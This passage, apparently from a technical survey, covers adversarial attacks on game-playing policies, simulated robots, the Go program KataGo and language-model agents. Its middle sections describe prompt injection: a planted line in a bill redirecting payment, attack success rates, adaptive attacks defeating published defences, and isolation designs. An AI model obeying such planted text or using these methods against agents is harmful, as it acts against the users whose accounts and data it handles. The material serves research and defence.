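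Johanson and colleagues also varied p from 0 to 1 against the models of PsOpti4 and A80 and plotted gain against exploitability. In both cases, gain rises steeply and then flattens as exploitability grows to several thousand, as in rock-paper-scissors. Giving up a small part of the maximum gain therefore removes most of the exploitability. These figures apply to the merged game, and a strategy's exploitability in full poker may differ.

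Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30 per cent less than the 106 won by the best response to S1239. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, compared with 111 for the restricted response to S1239. The best responses relied on details specific to one program, while the restricted ones mostly exploited weaknesses that both programs shared. The restricted response to S1239 won slightly more from its target than the best response did, which is possible because both were based on an imperfect model.

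Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, study a stricter requirement, which Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe as exploiting an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game in expectation. In a single game of rock-paper-scissors, only uniform play meets this requirement, which leaves no room to exploit the opponent. Repeated play can leave some room. If the opponent shows a hand too late and forfeits a point, a player who has been playing uniformly is one point above the game's value of 0. She can risk that point by playing paper in the next round, and her expected total will still be at least 0.

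Jeary and Turrini note that such methods have worked in small games whose equilibria are known in advance. In full-scale poker, the starting strategy is only an approximate equilibrium and is already exploitable. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore proposes a looser standard, under which adapting to an opponent must not make the strategy more exploitable. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* instead keeps a set of strategies that contains the opponent's true one with high probability, and guarantees the safe payoff with high probability. It tests this on repeated rock-paper-scissors and on a robot that learns to return table-tennis serves. An opponent could defeat this approach by playing one way until the model's confidence is high and then changing. Ganzfried writes in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information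 Games* (2025) that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information.

An equilibrium strategy loses its guarantee in games that are not zero-sum. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but a driver who keeps left will crash into one who keeps right. Preparing only for the worst case leads to extremely cautious play. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a compromise in which a player assumes that opponents are rational with a chosen probability and could do anything otherwise.

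### Robots that lose to a fallen opponent

Researchers can compute exploitability exactly only in fairly small games. *StratFormer* (2026), for example, tests its opponent modelling on Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and 936 distinguishable decision situations. In larger games, researchers train an opponent against a fixed policy and measure how much the opponent wins. Like any attack, this gives only an upper limit on the policy's worst-case return.

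Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against simulated robots that had learned by self-play, which means training against earlier versions of their opponents. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as many as their victims. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. The normal blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of episodes, and the adversarial blocker stopped it in 86 per cent, although it never stood up and mostly lay contorted on the ground.

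To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing the blocker's reported position with a typical starting position. The table gives the share of episodes the runner won.

| Runner | Normal blocker | Adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 53% | 14% |
| Blinded | 22% | 99% |

The blinded runner almost always got past the adversary, so the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner saw rather than by physically blocking it. Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the runner's losses, because blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1 per cent of episodes.

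The positions of the blocker's joints help the runner succeed against normal opponents, but an adversary can exploit the runner's reliance on them, much as with the weak cues in the betting game. Unlike in that game, no ε limits how far the adversary can move its joints. An ideal agent would never do worse for having seen its opponent, since it could ignore uninformative postures. The comparison with a blinded runner also exaggerates the cue's value, because that runner had never trained without the cue and might have done better if it had.

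Gleave and colleagues suspected that policies are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. In sumo wrestling, adversaries did much worse in bouts between four-legged robots, which have 15 joint coordinates, than in bouts between humanoids, which have 24. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, which could also explain the difference. The rules also restrict the adversary, because a humanoid wrestler that falls loses at once. The adversary therefore learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of bouts, while two others did much better.

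Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's success rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. When the runner trained only against the adversary, it lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. When it trained against both, the normal blocker's success rate rose from 48 to 57 per cent, so the runner lost some average performance. Against both retrained runners, new adversaries won at least as often as the original had, but they did so by lying down and tripping the runner up. Gleave and colleagues take this need for physical contact as a sign that the extra training had made the runner less easily confused.

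### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have come from poor play. KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, is far stronger than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then examines the positions that could follow. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

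Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. A rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. Without search, KataGo with this rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the unmodified version, and with search it won 461 of 1,000. The paper calls the two versions about equally strong, but these figures suggest a small loss of strength.

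Their second adversary uses what the paper calls a cyclic attack. A player in Go captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which even amateurs find easy. But it fails to do so, and typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the move before.

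| KataGo's search | Games won by the cyclic adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move even on expensive home computers. The last two results come from only 50 games each, but they show that a large amount of search helped without solving the problem. The adversary used only 600 visits per move. By a later estimate, its training took about a tenth as much computing as KataGo's. It plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

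Other networks share the weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

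### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. This stopped the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

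| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Cyclic and gift positions in training, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% |
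| | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Every defence failed against some new attack. For the convolutional networks, the attacks took between 5 and 26 per cent as much computing as the victim's training. For the transformer, the attack took more than four times as much computing as the victim's training, largely because the transformer had trained only briefly. Each defence made some attacks harder. For instance, the separately trained adversary almost stopped winning when KataGo searched more, but the adversary from the ninth round still won often. The ninth-round adversary trained after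 the final defence was finished, so the defended network had never played against it in training.

After the nine rounds, KataGo was 107 points weaker at 4,096 visits on the Elo scale of playing strength. A gap of 100 points on this scale means the stronger player wins about 64 per cent of games. The original network won 66 per cent of games against the defended one, which was still far above human level. In each round, 18 per cent of training games were against an adversary. The researchers kept this share low because, in preliminary tests, ordinary strength often dropped sharply when more than about a fifth of the training data came from games against the adversary. In the same tests, KataGo learned to beat the adversary more slowly when the share was below a twentieth.

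Nobody separately measured the effect of the defence based on hand-made positions on playing strength, because KataGo's general training continued and its networks became stronger overall. The transformer was slower to train and weaker with the same amount of computation per move. It needed 65,536 visits to reach an estimated superhuman level, compared with 64 for the December 2023 network.

These results do not prove that Go forces a trade-off, because a perfect player would win every game from a winning position, whatever the opponent did. The losses must come from training or from the limits of the network. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest that generating many different attacks with less computing might eventually produce a robust program.

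### Whether stronger policies are harder to exploit

KataGo is strong evidence that high average strength does not always bring robustness, even though a stronger player should have fewer weaknesses and self-play should find those that are easy to exploit. Idealised forms of self-play do converge to an equilibrium, but KataGo beats professionals and loses to an adversary that amateurs beat. These three results form a cycle, so no single rating can predict them all. Wang and colleagues note an earlier argument that such cycles become less common as players improve, but KataGo is in one while playing far above human level.

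Tseng and colleagues also tracked the transformer and a small convolutional network during training. As both became stronger at ordinary Go, they lost more often to the original cyclic adversary. This does not show that they became more exploitable, because that adversary had learned to beat a strong version of KataGo, and Wang and colleagues found that attacks that worked on KataGo at one stage of its training could fail at another. Earlier versions of the two networks may have had different weaknesses that an adversary trained against them would have found.

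Other results suggest that average performance and robustness can improve together. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained an agent called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bidding game with hidden digits, using a form of self-play designed to approach an equilibrium. In a small three-player version, newly trained exploiters won about one point per round against Solly after 10,000 training steps, and their winnings fell as Solly's training continued. The exploiters all used the same standard algorithm, so stronger ones might have won more. Tseng and colleagues also cite a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer that played better and handled cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, though it remained vulnerable.

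Training against a wider range of opponents may matter more than strength. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in the video game Street Fighter by training PPO exploiters against fixed policies. Almost all the policies trained with a population of opponents were harder to exploit than a policy trained in single-player mode. From further tests with human players, the paper concluded that current methods still struggle to learn strategies that cannot be exploited.

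## Language-model agents that act on untrusted text

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model. It receives a request in ordinary words, calls tools (functions that search the web, open files, send messages or transfer money), reads what they return, and chooses the next call. The model is the policy, the text it reads is the observation, and the tool call is the action. An opponent in Go can influence a policy only by placing stones, and anyone who can send an email to an inbox the agent reads has a similar influence over the agent.

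Agents are useful because they find details that the user did not provide. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents with requests such as paying the bill in a named file. The user gives neither the amount nor the account number, so the agent has to take both from the file. An attacker who can write to that file can add an instruction to send money somewhere else. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, and the agent carries them out with the user's permissions. Language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, since both reach the model as text. An agent that ignored the file would be safe from the attacker, but it could not pay the bill.

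### Where the comparison with sensors breaks down

With both the bill and the car's sensor, the more weight a policy gives to the source, the better it performs when the source is accurate and the worse it performs when someone has tampered with it.

Text has no natural ε, however, because the size of an edit is a poor measure of how much it changes the meaning. An attack on an Atari screen is small if no pixel changes by more than 1/255, but changing one digit of an account number can send money to a stranger, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. Tests of agents therefore limit where the attacker can write instead of how much the text can change. Prompt injection is closer to the adversarial blocker than to a false GPS reading, because the malicious email really is in the inbox and the agent reads it correctly. In AgentDojo's tests with the messaging program Slack,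 attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92 per cent of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker controls much of what the Slack tools return. Gleave and colleagues similarly suspected that a robot is more vulnerable to an opponent who controls many of the joints it observes.

A second difference is that an agent should sometimes follow instructions it finds in a document. A reading that is half a metre off is wrong whether or not an attacker caused it, but a bill is a request for payment, and a software project's setup guide consists of commands. An agent trained to ignore every embedded instruction would fail at paying bills or following setup guides. If a forged bill looks exactly like a real one, the agent faces the same problem as the player in the lamp game, where one reading fits two situations that need different actions. Unlike that player, the agent can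 ask the user or compare the account number with earlier payments, though each check takes time and makes the agent less independent.

### Three measures

Researchers usually report three figures.

- Tasks completed without attack, often called benign or clean utility, is the share of user requests that the agent fulfils when nobody interferes. It corresponds to clean return.
- Tasks completed under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent fulfils the user's request although someone has planted an instruction. It corresponds to attacked return.
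- Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Definitions of the second figure vary. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case only if the agent completes the user's task without causing harmful side effects, whereas *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method against injections, counts every case in which the agent completes the task. An agent that pays the user's bill but also pays the attacker would fail by the first definition and pass by the second.

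The attack success rate means little without the other two figures, because an agent that does nothing has a rate of zero. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, makes this point about defences that refuse many harmless actions. Adding figures together does not solve the problem. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) scores defences by adding the percentage of tasks completed under attack to the percentage of attacks that fail. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an undefended Llama model with 8 billion parameters scores 102 on this scale, while an agent that does nothing would score 100.

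### AgentDojo

AgentDojo has four simulated settings: an office with email and calendar, Slack, a travel agency, and a bank. Each setting has its own user tasks and attacker's goals, such as forwarding a security code. Pairing them gives 629 test cases from 97 user tasks. Ordinary code checks the final state of the simulated inbox or bank account to decide whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. Some earlier tests used a language model as the judge, which a planted instruction might also fool.

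These were some of the results in 2024, all under the same generic attack.

| Model | Completed without attack | Completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 51% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 50% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 52% | 11% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 35% | 8% |
| Command R+ | 25% | 25% | 1% |

Debenedetti and colleagues observed that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. This is partly because weak models often fail at the attacker's task too, so the 1 per cent for Command R+ is little evidence that it resists attacks. Claude 3 Opus was an exception to the trend. It completed almost as many tasks as GPT-4o, but attacks on it succeeded less than a quarter as often.

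They also added simple defences to GPT-4o. Repeating the user's request after every tool call raised the share of tasks completed from 69 to 86 per cent without an attack and from 50 to 67 per cent under attack, and lowered attack success to 28 per cent. The ordinary agent was therefore below the trade-off frontier, at least against this attack, much like the ordinary Hopper policy. A separate program that stopped the agent whenever it detected an injection gave so many false alarms that the agent completed only 21 per cent of tasks under attack.

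Another defence made the model choose its tools before it read any untrusted text. An agent asked to summarise emails then has no tool for sending one. The attack success rate fell to 7.5 per cent, and the agent completed 56 per cent of tasks under attack. But the method fails when one tool's result determines which tool the agent needs next. It also fails when the user's task and the attacker's goal require the same tools, as they do in 17 per cent of the test cases.

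### Benchmarks and scores in late 2026

AgentDojo is still widely used, but newer benchmarks test situations it omits. WASP places injections on realistic web pages. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), it also separates partial progress towards the attacker's goal from full success. AgentDyn covers shopping, GitHub and daily errands. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that its tasks are longer, require the agent to change its plans, and include helpful instructions from third parties. A defence that blocks all embedded instructions should therefore cause failures on AgentDyn that it would not cause on AgentDojo.

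Developers have made their own tests harder as models have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retires two older injection tests because recent models score near the maximum on both. On OpenAI's current tests of instructions planted in third-party content, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Such averages understate the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI also reports results on 1,810 attacks from public contests run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra with its safeguards and 27.0 per cent for Sol. If attempts were independent, the chance per attempt would be about 0.6 per cent for Astra and 2.1 per cent for Sol. The attacks date from early 2026, before Astra's release, so an attacker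 who targeted Astra directly might do better.

The contests also show how common the weakness is. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the success rate per attempt for 24 models in a November 2026 contest. The rates range from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's contests also collect other kinds of attack, so these rates may not measure prompt injection alone.

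An agent's vulnerability to attack can depend as much on its setting as on the model. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 98 per cent of the time, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently.

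### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Some defences change the model itself. SecAlign trains a model on examples with planted instructions so that it ignores them and answers the user's request. *Heads of Security* (2026) compares SecAlign with HoS, a method that adds learned gates to the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the next word. Each cell shows the tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed without attack, then under attack.

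| Benchmark | No defence | SecAlign | HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.7% / 36.2% | 67.0% / 63.9% | 58.5% / 52.4% |
| AgentDyn | 33.7% / 30.9% | 41.7% / 38.3% | 18.3% / 18.4% |
| WASP | 66.5% / 62.4% | 62.7% / 79.8% | 62.2% / 81.4% |

On AgentDojo, both defences increased the number of completed tasks even without an attack. On AgentDyn, HoS reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half, as one would expect when some embedded instructions are legitimate. SecAlign increased the number there, so the loss is not inevitable. On WASP, both defences lowered the score by about 4 percentage points without an attack. The defended agents scored higher under attack than without one, probably because the two scores come from different sets of tasks.

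Results for smaller models vary similarly. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, SecAlign lowered the attack success rate on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 27.1 to 1.4 per cent, while the share of tasks completed without attack stayed at 25 per cent. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* proposes training a model on its own past failures. A model trained this way completed 43.8 per cent of tasks without attack and had an attack success rate of 5.6 per cent. There are only 16 banking tasks, so the difference between 25 and 43.8 per cent is three tasks.

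Task completion rates can understate how much performance an agent loses when it is made more robust. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a suspicious request. An agent could resist the request by omitting it from the summary, but the user would probably want to know about it. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) measures this loss with 252 tool-use scenarios. Security is the share of cases in which the agent does not carry out the embedded instruction, and fidelity measures whether it still treats the text as part of the material it was given. Leading commercial models and SecAlign models all had security between 94 and 100 per cent. However, fidelity was 72.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and only 31.7 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model, which got much of its security by filtering out the suspicious text.

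OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trains its models against an automated attacker. During its own training, the attacker earned reward for making a set of defending models fail, while the defenders earned reward for resisting and for completing their original tasks. Without the reward for completing tasks, the defenders could succeed by doing nothing. OpenAI then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI states that normal capabilities were unaffected, based on general tests and its own tests for refusing legitimate requests. If so, this kind of training avoids most of the loss that max-min training caused on simulated robots, although a general capability test may not detect a loss of fidelity.

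### Attacks adapted to the defence

Most of these scores come from attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested, and weak attacks make defences look more robust than they are, as they do for simulated robots. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden help from a model. Their automated attackers repeatedly revised a text based on how the defended system responded. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

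In their original evaluations, most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero. Against adapted attacks, most had rates above 90 per cent. On AgentDojo, the rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent for Meta's version of SecAlign, and from as little as 1 per cent to more than 95 per cent for the defence that repeats the user's request. Three of four detection programs failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 per cent. The table's scores under attack for SecAlign and HoS are therefore upper limits on what those agents would achieve against a determined attacker.

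Training may still work despite these results. Nasr and colleagues point out that the trained defences had learned from fixed or weak attacks, and that adversarial training of image classifiers became useful only when the attacker adapted during training. GPT-Red applies that approach to language models. In a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. GPT-Red, however, outperformed human attackers on OpenAI's copy of a public injection contest, breaking GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios compared with their 13 per cent.

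### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The second main approach changes the system around the model, and none of the twelve defences used it. The best-known example is CaMeL (Debenedetti and others, 2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explain how CaMeL works.

1. A planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted text. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will call and in what order.
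2. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as the amount on a bill, a second model reads the text and returns only that value. This model cannot call tools.
3. Each value carries a label that records where it came from, and a policy check can block a tool call that would use the value in a forbidden way.

An instruction in the bill to forward the user's emails then has no effect, because the program contains no such step. A false account number is harder to stop, because without a policy check the program would send the payment to that account. A check that blocked every account number taken from a file would prevent the fraud but would also stop the agent from paying genuine bills.

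Designs such as CaMeL can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, write that designs of this kind often make agents much less useful and need workflows built by hand. *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, however, describes CaMeL's loss of utility on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. These assessments may differ because of the model, the tasks and whether the checks were on. CaMeL also takes much longer to run than filters or changes to the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

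Hu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to agents planning before they read the untrusted text. A program written in advance cannot respond to what the agent discovers later, but an agent that repairs software, for example, has to run a test, look at the error and change its plan. In their own design, Twin Agent, one agent reads the untrusted text but cannot act on it, and a second agent acts but sees only short hints from the first. The limit on a hint's length is an artificial perturbation budget. Longer hints help the second agent complete its task but give an attacker more room. Hu and colleagues report that the design completes many tasks while preventing injections. Its safety depends on short injections rarely working against the newest models, as they have observed so far, and a better attacker could change that.

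Strict isolation can offer a guarantee closer to a certificate. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents that labels every value. They proved that changing a program's untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of its trusted results unless the program explicitly makes an exception, though it may affect whether the program finishes. The proof-checking software Lean has verified the proof. CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found two ways for secret information to get past its tracking. Their own agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and attackers succeeded against their agent in only 2 of 1,296 runs.

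This kind of guarantee limits which information can influence which actions, but it does not ensure that the information is true. If a hotel's web page contains false praise, an agent that correctly treats the page as data rather than instructions may still recommend the hotel. Debenedetti and colleagues had already noted that isolation does not stop attacks that change only a tool's answer.

### Whether reasoning and stronger models help

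Many current models reason in writing before they act, and users can often let them reason for longer. In KataGo, more search made the cyclic attack less successful but did not stop it. The evidence for language-model agents is thinner. Attacks through the graphical interface succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 even when it used extended reasoning. But the coding test also differed in its setting, so comparing the two results cannot show whether the model would have done worse with less reasoning. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* finds that reasoning and larger models change the balance between security and fidelity but do not remove the ambiguity about what to do with embedded text.

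More reasoning should help most when the context reveals the attack, for example when a restaurant review contains an instruction to change a password. An agent cannot tell a perfectly forged bill from a real one by reasoning alone, though more reasoning may lead it to check with the user.

Stronger models have become both more capable and harder to attack since 2024, but that does not show that the trade-off has shrunk. Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and much harder to attack, but it also had more training against injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that planted instructions succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, compared with 3.32 per cent against the smaller Terra and 2.94 per cent against the smaller Luna. Capability alone therefore does not seem to explain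 the gains. The system cards give only one combination of performance and robustness per model. To measure the trade-off, a developer would have to train versions of one model with different amounts of protection and publish the tasks completed and the attack success rate for each, as Li and colleagues did for robots by varying κ.

Isolated designs require the model to write its plan in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* argues that this requirement will cause fewer task failures in models with better planning and programming skills. Better planning would not help with tasks whose next step depends on the contents of an untrusted document.

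## Methods that make policies less sensitive

Isolation protects a language-model agent by changing the system around the model. For simulated robots and games, researchers have mostly worked on changing the policy itself. They penalise the policy for reacting to small changes in its observations, train it against an adversary, limit the information it takes in, or average its decisions over added noise.

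### Penalising changes of action

If a false reading barely changes what a policy does, it should barely change the return. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a bound. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any false reading permitted there. From every starting state, the strongest adversary can then lower the return by at most

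C × D, where C = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward in one step)

The square of 1 − γ appears because the adversary can interfere at many steps and each interference can affect many later ones.

For long tasks the bound is too loose to serve as a certificate. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C is about 19,800, while no return can exceed 100, so the bound guarantees something only if D is below about half a per cent. The bound is useful because it identifies a quantity, D, that training can reduce.

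Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, using the inequality

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

In their PPO experiments, the policy draws each action from a normal distribution. A network supplies the mean μ(s), and the covariance Σ does not depend on the state. For two such distributions,

KL = ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

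With a single motor, the divergence is half the square of the change in the mean, measured in standard deviations. If a false reading moves the mean from 0.2 to 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the divergence is 0.02. The total variation is then at most 0.1, and its actual value is about 0.08.

For each state visited in training, their method, SA-PPO (state-adversarial PPO), finds the permitted reading with the largest divergence. It then adds κ times the sum of these divergences to the ordinary PPO loss. The bound depends on the worst state anywhere, but a rarely visited state where the policy is very sensitive adds little to the sum. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in average errors. BARPO's adversary looks for the same reading, but BARPO trains on the return under that reading instead of penalising the divergence directly.

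An ordinary gradient search for the worst reading never moves from the true reading, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there and so its slope is also zero. One version of SA-PPO therefore adds random noise to the search steps. The other computes an upper limit on how far the network's output can move, which takes only a constant factor more computation than running the network. These are the two versions that performed differently on Hopper and Walker2d.

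Zhang and colleagues also added a penalty of this kind to DDPG, an algorithm whose policies output a single action instead of probabilities. Each cell gives the clean return, then the lowest return under five attacks, for the median of 11 trained policies.

| Task | Ordinary DDPG | DDPG with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 / 142 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| Hopper | 3,302 / 606 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
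| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 / 790 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

The penalty more than doubled the clean return on Walker2d and raised it by half on Ant. With PPO on Humanoid, it raised the clean return from 5,271 to 6,624 and the lowest return under attack from 884 to 6,074. These gains are compatible with a trade-off because a policy below the frontier can improve on both measures. Ordinary DDPG was far below the frontier on Ant, where ordinary PPO had a return of 5,687.

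The penalty noticeably lowers the clean return where ordinary training already works well. In their 2021 paper on learned adversaries, Zhang and colleagues report that SA-PPO lowered the clean return from 7,117 to 3,632 on HalfCheetah and from 5,687 to 4,292 on Ant. On Hopper, the clean return was only 1,436 with the strongest penalty they tried.

The 2021 paper also explains why a stronger penalty does not always help. Some fragility comes from the network, which may respond erratically to tiny changes in its input. The rest comes from the behaviour the policy has learned. A car that drives very close to the wall may steer almost identically for every permitted reading and still crash, because at that distance a slight steering error is enough. The penalty makes the steering less sensitive to the readings but does not train the car to keep further from the wall.

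For DQN, which chooses from a short list of actions, the penalty pushes the preferred action's estimated value above all the others by a small margin c at every permitted reading. This can distort the estimates for the other actions. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 9.5, and c is 1. Training can satisfy the penalty by lowering the second and third estimates to 9, which also erases the difference between them. A small c limits the distortion, because the penalty stops pushing once the margin reaches c and the ordinary training loss pulls the estimates back towards the true values. The distortion does not harm an agent that always takes its highest-rated action, but an agent with a safety rule that sometimes blocks its first choice might pick a poor substitute.

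### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training can teach a policy to keep away from hazards such as walls, because crashing under attack lowers its reward during training. Early attempts mostly failed. According to the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, a DQN policy trained with attacks on half of its Pong frames scored 10 instead of 21 when it was not attacked, and still lost every point when it was. These early attacks usually followed the gradient of a value estimate and were fairly weak.

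ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), the method in the 2021 paper, alternates between training the policy and training a second network to attack it.

1. Hold the policy fixed. PPO updates the adversary in the same way as in the SA-RL attack.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. The policy acts on the disturbed readings, and PPO updates the policy.

During the second step, the policy faces a partially observable MDP, so a memory of past readings helps. On the paper's grid with traps, a standard solver for such problems found a controller with eight memory states that almost eliminated the adversary's effect. For the robots, Zhang and colleagues gave the policy an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

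The table compares the methods on four robots. Each cell gives the clean return, then the lowest return under attack. The BARPO figures come from Li and colleagues, whose six tests included the PA-AD attack. The tests for the other methods did not include it, so BARPO's were somewhat harder.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | ATLA with memory and penalty | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
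| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 5,024 / 2,825 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 4,837 / 3,181 |

ATLA alone barely protected Ant, the robot with the most inputs, where the network's own erratic responses probably matter most. Adding memory and an SA-style penalty to ATLA gave the highest attacked return on every robot. The combination also had a much higher clean return than SA-PPO on Ant and HalfCheetah, so SA-PPO's large losses there were avoidable. On Hopper and Walker2d, it had a higher attacked return than SA-PPO but a lower clean return. Compared with ordinary PPO, its clean return was 6 per cent lower on Ant, 13 per cent lower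 on HalfCheetah and 14 per cent lower on Walker2d, but 4 per cent higher on Hopper.

Memory by itself did not make policies robust. On HalfCheetah, the reward of an LSTM policy trained without an adversary fell from 5,609 to −886 under attack. Its training did not reward using past readings to counter false ones.

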